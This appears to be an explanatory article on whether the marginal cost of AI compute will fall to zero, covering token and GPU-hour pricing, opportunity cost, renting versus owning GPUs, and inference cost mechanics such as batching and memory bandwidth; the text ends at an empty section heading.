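# Whether the marginal cost of AI compute will fall to zero, and how renting GPUs compares with owning them

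## What do marginal cost, a token and a GPU-hour mean?

AI compute is the computing work of making and running AI models, most of which is done on specialised chips in large data centres. Companies buy and sell it mainly by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. The marginal cost of compute is the extra cost of producing one more token or GPU-hour. Some investors and AI executives expect it to fall to zero, as the cost of copying a program did. But startups report growing AI bills, and chip rents rose through most of 2026. Both sides can have their facts right, because "the cost of AI" covers several different quantities.

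### Fixed, average and marginal cost

Suppose a company spends $10 million writing a program and then sells it as a download. The $10 million is a fixed cost: it stays the same whether the company sells one copy or a hundred million. Sending out one more copy uses a little bandwidth, worth perhaps a tenth of a cent, and that is the marginal cost. The average cost is the total divided by the number of copies, which comes to:

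average cost = fixed cost ÷ number of copies + marginal cost

The average cost per copy is just over $10 at a million copies and about 10 cents at a hundred million. It keeps falling towards the marginal cost, which stays constant. The economist Hal Varian called this pattern the baseline case for information goods in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001). He observed that physical products rarely show it because nearly every production process runs into a limit on capacity. Chips come close, since a plant costs several billion dollars and one more chip costs only a few dollars.

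Marginal cost matters because it sets a floor under prices. In his 2026 Stratechery essay *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the analyst Ben Thompson imagines a factory that cost $1,000 and makes widgets at a marginal cost of $10 each. As long as widgets sell for more than $10, the owner will keep making them, even if the sales never pay back the $1,000. But the owner may refuse to build a second factory at such a price.

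For that reason economists distinguish two marginal costs. Short-run marginal cost is the cost of one more unit on equipment that is already in place and otherwise idle. Long-run marginal cost is the cost of one more unit when the producer must buy new equipment to make it. The two differ greatly for AI hardware. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) considers a server with eight Nvidia H100s, a model of GPU (the kind of chip on which companies train and run most AI models). The server costs $350,000 and draws 5 kilowatts. With electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, an hour of power costs $1 before cooling, which is roughly the whole short-run marginal cost if the server would otherwise be idle. Spreading the purchase price over about 17,500 hours, or two years of running day and night, adds $20, which brings the total to $21 an hour, or about $2.60 per GPU. The marginal cost of an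 hour is therefore about twenty times higher for an operator who has to order new servers than for one with spare servers.

Often, though, all of an operator's servers are busy and new ones are months away. The relevant cost is then opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of using something is the value of the best other use its owner could have made of it. In an example from Econlib, an economics reference site, the cost of an evening at the cinema is the price of the ticket plus the pleasure of the book the filmgoer would otherwise have read.

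Microsoft, for example, can rent its GPUs to customers through Azure, its cloud business, or keep them for its own products and research. Thompson quotes its finance chief, Amy Hood, telling investors that Azure's growth would have been above 40 percent if the company had given Azure all the GPUs that came online over two quarters. If a customer would pay $2.60 per GPU-hour for the eight-GPU server, an owner who uses it for an internal project gives up about $21 of rent every hour, however little electricity the project uses.

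Thompson goes further and treats electricity as a fixed cost, reasoning that anyone who owns AI chips will run them around the clock regardless. By that convention, the marginal cost of AI output is already close to zero. The more common practice, at least for physical goods, is to count electricity as a marginal cost. The choice matters less than it seems to, because electricity accounts for only one dollar in twenty-one of the total cost.

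### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a program built around billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the parameters until it predicts text well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training costs the same however many people later use the model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts this cost at $1 million to $400 million per model and calls it a sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover. Each inference request adds a cost that depends on chip time, memory speed and energy. The cost per request falls as the operator processes more requests together, until the hardware is full.

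Model companies bill by the token, which is often only part of a word. Business customers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send a request to a model on another company's machines and get the answer back. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of token on the bill: the customer's prompt, the completion that comes back, the "reasoning" text that some models produce before answering, and cached tokens, which are parts of a prompt that the provider has already processed and can reuse cheaply. Completion tokens cost more than prompt tokens because a model takes in a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time.

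Nobody can store or resell tokens, as Du points out, because the model uses up the purchase in producing the answer. A software company can sell copies of the same file forever, but a server operator has a limited number of tokens to sell each hour and loses any that go unsold, much like empty seats on a flight.

The split between the two kinds of computation fits into a short formula. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that training takes 6nd arithmetic operations and inference 2nt, where n is the size of the model in parameters, d the number of tokens in the training data and t the number of tokens sold. If one dollar buys E operations, then:

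total cost = 6nd/E + 2nt/E

Selling one more token adds 2n/E to the cost, however much training data the model used. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 trillion trillion operations, and each token sold afterwards takes 200 billion. The seller will have spent as much on inference as on training once it has sold 30 trillion tokens, which is three times the size of the training data. Under this formula, that ratio is the same for every model. The formula tends to understate the cost of inference because it assumes that a dollar buys as many useful operations in inference as in training. Generating tokens tends to keep a chip waiting for its memory, as *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* stresses, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

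*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) gives the cost of a token as the training cost divided by all the tokens the model will ever produce, plus the marginal cost of inference. This is the same formula as for the downloadable program, with the cost of training in place of the cost of writing the program. How small the marginal cost of inference is remains an open question.

### GPU-hours and the ways of paying for compute

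Chipmakers first designed GPUs (graphics processing units) to draw images on screens, but their ability to do thousands of small calculations at once also suits AI models. The H100, H200, B200 and B300 are successive Nvidia models. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so one GPU working for a thousand hours and a thousand GPUs working for one hour both make a thousand GPU-hours. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) quotes a manager at the reseller World Wide Technology who imagines a one-year deal for 1,000 B300s at $5 per GPU-hour, which comes to 8.76 million GPU-hours and about $44 million.

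A GPU-hour is a unit of GPU time, and a token is a unit of output. Dividing the hourly cost by the number of tokens produced in that hour gives the cost per token. A server that costs $21 an hour and produces 42 million tokens in that time makes them for 50 cents per million. If requests arrive for only half that number, the same server's cost rises to $1 per million tokens. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes a rent of $2 per H100-hour for this conversion. A GPU's utilisation is the share of its available hours, or of its capacity, spent on paid or useful work.

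A company can get compute in three ways. The first is to pay per token for someone else's model. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which compares the options for security teams, calculates the bill by adding up, for each request, input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price. The customer owns no hardware and pays nothing in a month without requests.

A company can rent GPUs and run a model on them itself. Its bill is the number of GPUs times the hourly rate times the hours, with no charge per token. The GPUs need enough memory to hold the model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the company must pay for at least three GPUs even if it receives no requests. Providers rent GPUs on demand by the hour at a posted rate. Spot rental is cheaper, but it uses spare capacity that the provider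 can withdraw. Under a contract, the customer commits to a fixed term at a negotiated rate.

The company can instead buy the GPUs, paying their purchase price, or acquisition cost. To compare buying with renting, it needs an hourly cost of ownership, which is the purchase price spread over the hours of the hardware's useful life, plus the hourly cost of power, space, upkeep and capital (the interest on a loan, or what the money would have earned elsewhere). The number of years over which the owner spreads the price is the depreciation period. Published estimates do not all count the same items. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), for example, includes depreciation, power and maintenance in its formula but not the cost of capital.

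A buyer's marginal cost depends on which of these it chooses. A company that pays per token has no fixed cost for compute, and its marginal cost is the seller's full price. For a company that owns its GPUs, nearly all compute costs are fixed for years, and until the machines reach capacity, one more token costs only a little electricity.

### Who sells to whom

Each firm in the industry charges a price that shows up as a cost in the accounts of the next.

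| Firm | What it pays for | What it charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker, such as Nvidia | Chip design, factory capacity | GPUs and servers |
| Hyperscaler, one of the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google | GPUs, buildings, electricity | GPU-hours, and tokens from models it hosts |
| Neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs, such as CoreWeave or Nebius | GPUs, buildings, electricity, interest | Mostly GPU-hours |
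| Model company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | GPU-hours, researchers, data | Tokens and subscriptions |
| Startup that builds on a model | Tokens or GPU-hours | Its own software |

Neoclouds are the newest of these. The research firm Gartner defines them as cloud providers built specifically for AI and other high-performance work (Gibson, 2026, *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market*). Many are young and carry a lot of debt, which worries investors (The Information, *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*). Their customers include startups as well as the big model companies. One startup, LlamaIndex, rents from CoreWeave and now cares more about fast responses and capacity for sudden peaks in demand than about the supply of chips (Stevens, 2026, *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*).

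Middlemen take a share of what customers pay. The World Wide Technology manager expected about 5 percent of the hypothetical B300 contract, or a couple of million dollars. OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, charges 5.5 percent on the credits they buy, according to Demirer and colleagues. The same researchers counted 27 companies offering inference early in 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of them running open models, whose files anyone may download.

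Some firms, such as Google, both develop models and rent out the computers that run them. When such a firm uses its own computers, the cost is the rent it could have charged someone else. For a startup with no hardware, the cost is the price it is charged for tokens. Xing compares tokens in a software business to steel in a factory, a raw material whose price directly affects the margin on the finished product. If the electricity behind a million tokens costs a cent and the model company charges a dollar, the startup's marginal cost for those tokens is a dollar.

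### Four meanings of "the cost of AI falls to zero"

People who predict a cost of zero mean that the cost will become too small to affect decisions. It can't literally reach zero, because chips wear out and electricity costs money. The prediction can still refer to four different things.

The marginal cost of AI can refer to the cost of copying a model. A finished model is a file, and copying it costs no more than copying any other large file. Anyone can now copy the open models released by companies such as Meta and DeepSeek at near-zero cost, but they still have to provide the compute to run them.

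Marginal cost may also mean the cost of producing one more token. On an idle server, this is already little more than the cost of power. If the producer must buy new servers, the cost includes the hardware and can approach zero only if hardware becomes very cheap or each server produces vastly more tokens than it does now.

A buyer usually wants a result of a given quality, such as a contract summary as good as the best model of 2023 could write. The cost of that result can move differently from the cost of a token. If the price of tokens drops from $10 to $1 per million but the summary takes 20,000 tokens instead of 1,000, its cost rises from one cent to two. Demirer and colleagues found that, across the market, the price of matching the best model of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, while the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat because they kept moving to better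 models.

Finally, a user's total bill is price times quantity, so it can grow even as prices fall. The Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, reported that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about half. These figures cover all AI spending, not only tokens. Across all private employers, the 2026 figure would total roughly $280 billion.

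## Does AI have the same cost structure as software?

People agree that a finished model is as cheap to copy as a program, but disagree about what it costs to run. Those who expect AI to become nearly free think of a model's answer as much like a download. Their critics point out that every answer occupies an expensive chip for a while. Both sides draw on a theory that economists developed in the 1990s for books, films and programs.

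### The theory of information goods

Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Information Rules*, define information as anything that a computer can store as bits, from baseball scores to films. All of it has the same cost pattern as the downloadable program. Sellers can't set prices by adding a markup to unit cost, because that cost is about zero. They have to charge what the product is worth to the customer, as publishers do when they sell the hardback to impatient readers and the paperback to patient ones some months later.

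The theory depends on a condition that Varian (1998) lists among the cost features of information in *The Information Economy*, a set of lecture slides: "no significant capacity constraints". Software companies avoid these constraints partly because customers run the software on their own machines. Someone who buys a word processor uses a computer they have already paid for, and the software company bears none of that cost. Shapiro and Varian distinguish information from the equipment that delivers it by comparing them to wine and its bottle. A language model needs very expensive equipment, and when a customer uses the model through an API, the seller has to supply that equipment.

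Rifkin, in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014), extended the idea from information to most of the economy. A firm uses new technology to lower its marginal cost, cuts its price and takes customers from its rivals, who then have to do the same. Rifkin expects this to continue until marginal cost is close to zero and profit disappears. In *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism*, a 2014 New York Times article, he estimated that the process would take about two decades, and pointed to solar and wind power, where the equipment is costly but each further unit of energy costs little. He told Prospect in an interview that the economists Lawrence Summers and Brad DeLong had seen a problem years earlier. Economists regard a price equal to marginal cost as efficient, but if marginal cost is zero, that price recovers none of the investment. By Rifkin's account, Summers and DeLong wanted to solve this by allowing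 temporary monopolies.

Rifkin leaves fixed costs out of his definition, so his claim is about short-run marginal cost. A solar farm can run for one more sunny hour at almost no extra cost, but its owner can't sell more power than the panels deliver without buying more panels. A review of the book published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes the same objection using the example of a bridge. One more car costs nothing when the bridge is clear. At rush hour it slows down everyone else, so the marginal cost of a crossing is high even though the owner spends no more than before. Building a bridge wide enough never to fill up would waste money.

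The reviewer also recalls a dispute between the economists Harold Hotelling and Ronald Coase. Hotelling thought that competition would push a bridge's toll down to the marginal cost of a crossing and that the government would have to pay for the bridge. Coase expected owners to find ways of covering the cost themselves. The reviewer suggests they could combine a regular access fee with a toll that rises when the bridge is busy. AI companies already charge in both ways, through subscriptions and per-token billing, although their price per token doesn't usually change with traffic.

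### The case for a cost near zero

Casado and Wang (2023) applied the idea to AI in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They argued that the microchip brought the marginal cost of compute to zero, the internet did the same for distribution, and generative AI "promises to bring the marginal cost of creation to zero".

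Their evidence is a comparison with human labour. Making an image with a large model cost about a tenth of a cent in compute and took about a second. They estimate that the same job would cost $100 and take a designer an hour, which they consider an underestimate, and conclude that the model is 100,000 times cheaper and 3,600 times faster. For existing services in general, they expect savings of a thousandfold to ten thousandfold. They credit the microchip and the internet with gains of about the same size. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, took 30 seconds to calculate a missile trajectory that took at least 30 hours by hand.

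"Zero" here means small compared with a designer's fee. The seller still pays a tenth of a cent for every image, and Casado and Wang call inference a variable cost. They also count only the compute. Suppose a designer rejects 49 images, accepts the fiftieth and spends ten minutes on the job at $60 an hour. The compute costs 5 cents and the designer's time costs $10, so the job is about ten times cheaper than before, and free compute would hardly make it cheaper. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, similarly argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors.

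Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that as machines take over the production of data centres, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He imagines robots that mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He puts the energy use of an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys the electricity for almost 15,000 such queries.

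Altman's limit is low but not zero, and hardware would have to become much cheaper before anyone reached it. The eight-GPU server from the earlier example costs $20 an hour in hardware and $1 in power. For the hardware to cost no more than the power, the server's price would have to fall by 95 percent, from $350,000 to $17,500, or the server would have to run for 40 years instead of two. Faster chips alone would not close this gap. If a new server had the same price and power draw but produced twice as many tokens, each token would cost half as much, but hardware would still account for $20 of every $21 spent.

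The electricity cost per token can fall too. In the blog post *tokens too cheap to meter*, jyn (2026) predicts that tokens will be as cheap as electricity within the decade, partly because GPU energy efficiency doubles about every two years. At that pace, the electricity used to produce a token would cost about a thirtieth as much after ten years.

For now, Altman talks about scarcity as much as his critics do. In a 2025 blog post quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that ten gigawatts of compute might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that a shortage would force a choice between them. He proposed building a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new infrastructure every week. A gigawatt would power 200,000 of the example servers, which would cost $70 billion before buildings and cooling. At a BlackRock summit in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says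 Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, Altman said that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like water, and also that it should become "too cheap to meter". The two remarks are consistent if he expects a long period of metering first.

The case for a cost near zero makes four assumptions:

- An answer from a model is an information good, expensive the first time and cheap to repeat.
- Operators have spare capacity, so serving one customer takes nothing away from another.
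- Hardware will become so cheap that adding capacity costs little.
- The computing needed for a useful result will not grow as fast as the price of computing falls.

### Is the comparison a category error?

In *Category Errors In the Analysis of the Economics of AI*, a post on the blog Streetwise Professor, Pirrong (2026) argues that getting an answer from a model is unlike copying a program because every use takes power, water and GPUs. The marginal cost is therefore positive and "arguably high". He accuses AI forecasters, including Elon Musk, of ignoring the scarcity of these resources. He thinks companies will have to pick the uses that are worth paying for, so they cannot simply replace everyone with AI.

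Pirrong gives no figures, and a cost above zero can still be tiny. At Altman's rate of 0.34 watt-hours per query, the example 5-kilowatt server would answer about 14,700 queries an hour, at roughly 0.14 cents each including hardware. Someone who asks ten questions a day would cost the operator about 43 cents a month, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would spend $1.4 million a day. A software company spends almost nothing when people use a billion copies of its program.

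Most of what customers buy from a model is also new, such as a summary of their own contract or a fix for their own code. Each of these is a first copy, which the operator has to pay to produce. Once an answer is written, a million people can read it at no extra cost, as Shapiro and Varian would predict.

Highgamma, a commenter on Pirrong's post, pointed out an exception. A company can pay a model once to write a program, then run the program at the usual low cost of software. Suppose a model writes a script for $50 of tokens and the script sorts a million invoices. The AI cost is 0.005 cents per invoice. Sending every invoice to the model would cost 0.14 cents each, or about $1,400 in total. Highgamma concedes that this works only for tasks that ordinary software can do, and doubts that there are enough of them to justify the enormous fixed costs.

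Pirrong also expects AI to be an increasing-cost industry, in which each unit costs more as the industry grows because suppliers can provide more chips and power only at higher prices. Microsoft's warning to investors in January 2026 that rising memory prices would affect its capital spending gives this view some support. But better software can get more work out of the same chips. Friar reports in the OpenAI essay that one of the company's models helped rewrite the software that runs its models, cutting the cost of serving them by 20 percent. The cost of a token will rise only if input prices rise faster than such savings accumulate, and Pirrong offers no evidence on whether they will.

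### Did reasoning models bring marginal cost back?

In a January 2025 post that Stratechery quotes, Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, declared that "marginal costs now exist again." He had in mind o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He argued that internet companies could build their infrastructure, fill it with users and make money because each additional user cost them almost nothing. With reasoning models, he wrote, costs rise with use, so the hyperscalers will have to keep spending heavily on equipment.

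The cost of an answer depends on how much the model writes. At 50 cents per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs 0.025 cents. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer costs just over half a cent, or 21 times as much. Agents, which are models that work through many steps without human input, use far more tokens. According to Friar, agentic work through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, accounts for 99.8 percent of the output tokens used within the company each week.

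Marginal costs had never gone away, since a chatbot that answers immediately also occupies a GPU. But now more computing produced a better answer, and O'Laughlin saw no practical limit to this except money. A software company, in contrast, can't improve a customer's spreadsheet program by spending more on the download.

But better results don't always require more tokens. Friar describes a test on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, in which OpenAI changed only how the system around a model kept track of its earlier reasoning. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while using a sixth as many output tokens. If savings like this keep coming, O'Laughlin's cost per answer could shrink again, unless customers spend the savings on harder tasks.

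### Thompson's opportunity-cost argument

Thompson agrees with O'Laughlin that compute will remain scarce, but thinks the cost involved is opportunity cost rather than marginal cost. He expects every AI chip to run all the time anyway, so the owner only has to decide who gets each hour, and giving it to one customer means refusing another.

His main example is Microsoft. On its January 2026 earnings call, an analyst remarked that capital spending was growing faster than investors had expected and Azure perhaps a little more slowly. Amy Hood, the finance chief, explained that Microsoft allocates GPUs first to the Copilot assistants in its own products, then to research and development, and that Azure's customers get the remainder. Azure had grown 39 percent, and Hood thought it could have grown more than 40 percent if it had received all the new GPUs. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added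 that Microsoft did not want to maximise only one of its businesses, and that it considered each customer's lifetime value when allocating GPUs.

Microsoft gave up some Azure revenue because it expected Copilot to earn more in the long run. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) later reported the first quarterly revenue that Microsoft has published for Azure, $33.2 billion, up 48 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $22.4 billion in the earlier quarter, so each percentage point of growth was worth roughly $220 million a quarter. In July 2026 Copilot was still getting chips before Azure customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

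The Anthropic example is more speculative. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave only a limited number of companies access to it. Anthropic said this was for security. Thompson thinks compute was also a reason. The company was already short of capacity for its existing models, and subscribers on flat monthly plans pay nothing extra for another request. If Anthropic had given them Mythos, they would have used chips that could have served customers who pay by use.

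Thompson expects Anthropic to escape the shortage by renting capacity from hyperscalers and neoclouds at high prices, which would turn the opportunity cost into an ordinary expense. Fixed supply creates a similar tradeoff between companies. Anthropic has arranged to buy a large number of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. TSMC, which manufactures them, has limited capacity, so Thompson thinks Anthropic is in effect taking chips from Google.

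Thompson is less convincing when he says that Meta faces no opportunity cost in serving consumers because it has no cloud business to supply. Meta could use the same chips to train models or lease them to another company, so he is right only if Meta has ruled out such uses or if they are worth very little.

### Short-run and long-run cost

These writers partly disagree because they have different situations in mind. The table shows the marginal cost of using the example server for an hour in three of those situations, assuming it produces 42 million tokens an hour. Real output depends on the model and the number of requests.

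| Situation | Cost per server-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The server would otherwise be idle | $1 | 2.4 cents |
| The operator has to buy another server | $21 | 50 cents |
| All servers are full, and another customer would pay $4 per GPU-hour | $32 | 76 cents |

Thompson's marginal cost is the $1, which he rounds down to zero, and his opportunity cost is the $32. Pirrong counts GPUs among the scarce resources, which puts him closer to the $21. But a query occupies a GPU for a moment rather than using it up, and that time costs the owner something only if somebody else wants it or the owner has to buy another chip.

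A server can be in more than one of these situations in a day. Suppose it is full for eight hours and nearly idle for the other sixteen. Its hardware costs $480 a day, all of which counts toward the busy hours, because daytime demand is the reason for owning the server. Tokens then cost $1.45 per million in the busy hours and 2.4 cents per million at night. Like the rush-hour toll on the bridge, the cost of a token depends on the time of day.

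Over a longer period, the three costs affect one another. If customers will pay more than $21 an hour, operators gain by ordering more servers, which eventually brings rents down towards $21. If customers will pay less, operators stop ordering servers but keep running the ones they have, like the owner of Thompson's widget factory. Rents can stay far from $21 until new chips arrive or old ones wear out, and the shortage of 2026 kept them high.

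These positions depend on different assumptions, and Casado and Wang's is the easiest to defend. It requires only that AI stay much cheaper than the person who would otherwise do the work, which could be true at $21 an hour as well as at $1. Altman's prediction requires hardware prices to collapse, which in his account depends on robots that do not yet exist in the necessary numbers. Pirrong's forecast of rising costs requires chips and power to get more expensive faster than engineers can make them produce more tokens. O'Laughlin's argument requires customers to keep paying for longer computations.

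AI compute would have the same cost structure as software only if there were a permanent surplus of chips. Builders can create a surplus by overestimating demand. But few people would pay $350,000 for a new server if they expected to rent it out for little more than the price of its electricity, so the surplus would end as the old machines wore out.

Thompson's argument holds only if the chips stay busy. Microsoft reported in January that demand exceeded supply, and Azure's growth rose from 39 to 48 percent over the next three quarters, which suggests that customers were waiting for capacity. Thompson accepts that the shortage could end in theory, once AI is good enough for enough purposes and the world has enough chips to serve them, but he says this prospect "feels further away than ever". Casado and Wang themselves expect cheaper creation to increase demand by more than enough to offset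 the lower cost, as cheaper computing did before, which would prolong the shortage and keep the chips busy.

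## What does it cost to produce one more token?

The earlier figure of 50 cents per million tokens assumed that the example server produces 42 million tokens an hour. Servers with eight H100s running models of the same size and design have generated from about one million to about 80 million output tokens an hour. The server costs the same either way, so a token costs about 80 times as much at the slowest rate as at the fastest.

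### From the GPU-hour to the token

The calculation takes one division:

cost per million tokens = cost of a GPU-hour ÷ millions of tokens the GPU produces in that hour

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, free software for running language models, ran DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters. Each GPU that was writing answers produced about 2,787 tokens per second, or about 10 million an hour. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, most of which is the purchase price spread over two years, a million tokens cost 26 cents.

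Electricity accounts for very little of the full cost of a token. The example server uses $1 of power an hour, or 12.5 cents per GPU. Spread over 10 million tokens, that comes to 1.25 cents per million, so the full cost is about twenty times the short-run marginal cost, about the same ratio as for an hour of the server. *Beyond Benchmarks* multiplies the power bill by 1.3 to 1.5 to cover cooling and other data-centre overhead, which would raise the 1.25 cents to 1.6–1.9 cents.

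### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Running a model has two stages: prefill, which reads the prompt in a single pass through the model, and decode, which writes the answer and needs a new pass for every token. The SGLang developers gave the two stages separate GPUs, because new prompts keep interrupting half-written answers when the same GPUs do both. The figure of 2,787 tokens per second covers only the decode GPUs, so the 26 cents leaves out the cost of prefill.

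Reading is cheaper per token, but prompts are often longer than answers. In the same test, a server read 52,300 tokens per second from 2,000-token prompts, or 11 cents per million tokens. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, reading costs 0.022 cents and writing costs 0.013 cents. To recover both costs from the answer alone, the operator would have to charge about 71 cents per million output tokens. LMSYS's own estimate is 20 cents per million output tokens, which matches a price of $2 per GPU-hour with no allowance for reading.

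### Memory bandwidth and batching

Writing tokens is slow because the GPU spends most of the time fetching numbers, not calculating with them. For every token, it has to move the model's parameters from its memory to its arithmetic units. Its memory bandwidth is the speed at which it can do this. In *Inference economics of language models*, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI models the consequences, and the simplest version of his model needs only a few quantities.

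An H100 can fetch 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory and do about 1,000 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, and the GPU must fetch all of them for each token, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes two operations per parameter, or 0.016 milliseconds per token. When the GPU serves a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time. It writes about 206 tokens a second, so at $2.60 an hour, a million tokens cost $3.50.

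The remedy is batching, which means serving many users in the same pass. The GPU fetches the parameters once and uses them to write one token for each user. If b is the number of users, N the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth and C the number of operations per second, then:

time per pass = the larger of pN/B (fetching) and 2Nb/C (arithmetic)

GPU time per token = time per pass ÷ b

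As long as fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, adding a user doesn't lengthen the pass. Everyone still gets tokens at the same speed, and the cost per token is inversely proportional to the number of users. The two times become equal at a batch of pC/2B users, about 300 for an H100. Beyond that, each added user lengthens the pass, so everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

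At 300 users, the formula gives about 62,000 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured a peak of 6,238, about a tenth of that, for nearly the same model on one H100. The formula leaves out the time spent reading prompts, the software overhead, and the KV cache (key-value cache), which holds intermediate results from the conversation so far. The GPU keeps a cache for each user and has to read it again for every new token.

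Batching doesn't reduce the cost of reading these notes, because users can't share them. Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and stores about 360 kilobytes of notes per token of text. After 100,000 tokens of text, the GPU must read 36 gigabytes of notes to write one more token. At $2 per GPU-hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens written. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its notes to about 60 kilobytes per token, so the same reading costs about a sixth as much.

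Erdil also uses the model to explain why sellers charge less for prompt tokens. He estimates that a GPU uses about 17 percent of its arithmetic capacity when generating tokens and probably at least 50 percent when processing a prompt, which suggests that a prompt token should cost about a third as much as a generated one.

### Model size and speed

A larger model takes longer to fetch and needs more arithmetic for each token. In the full version of the model, Erdil picks the setup that customers would prefer if they valued speed very highly, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth at least eight times as much to them. The results assume H100s at $2 an hour:

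| Model | Tokens per second for each user | GPUs per copy of the model | Users in a batch | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | 23 | 197 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 (design from an outside report) | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but costs less per token and generates text almost twice as fast. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its parameters sit in separate groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In total, a token uses about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

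The same model cost 20 cents per million tokens in the LMSYS test, also at $2 per GPU-hour. This differs from Erdil's $1.10 partly because Erdil's figure is calculated and LMSYS's is measured, but LMSYS also served tokens much more slowly. Its users waited two to five seconds for the first token and then got about ten tokens a second, less than a tenth of the speed in the table.

An operator can generate each user's tokens faster by splitting the model across more GPUs, so that each GPU has less data to read from memory. But the GPUs have to exchange partial results many times in every pass, and the delay grows with each GPU added. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 189 tokens per second on 24 GPUs, and adding more would slow it down. The exchanges also take longer for larger batches, so an operator who wants speed has to serve fewer users at once and charge each of them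 more.

Operators can improve this tradeoff with techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding makes Llama 3.1 405B about twice as fast at the same cost per token.

*Beyond Benchmarks* shows that users get slower responses when an operator fills its machines. The company Winning Health ran the tests, sending 2,993 medical requests through its own models on two Nvidia A800 GPUs that together cost $1.58 an hour. With one model, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the total time from 2,034 seconds to 774 and the cost from 89 cents to 34. Six times as many simultaneous requests raised output per second only 2.6 times. With another of the company's models, going from 48 simultaneous requests to 128 saved less than four cents on a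 20-cent job and cut each user's speed from 16 tokens per second to 7.

Serving each user faster adds less to the cost per token on newer hardware. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis benchmarks DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and calculates costs using its July 2026 estimates of what a hyperscaler pays to own each chip. In its *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, the cost on H100s rises from $0.59 to $2.18 per million tokens as the required speed per user increases and the number of users served together falls from about 95 to 16. On the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer Nvidia GPUs, the cost rises only from 8 to 11 cents over the same range of speeds. These figures aren't comparable with the 26 cents because SemiAnalysis counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens.

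The advantage depends on how fast users want their answers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens per second from each GPU, 2.7 times its H100 result. SemiAnalysis estimates that the newer GPU costs about 1.6 times as much per hour, so its tokens would be about 40 percent cheaper. At 75 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis found that output differed by up to 55 times.

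### How much did sellers add?

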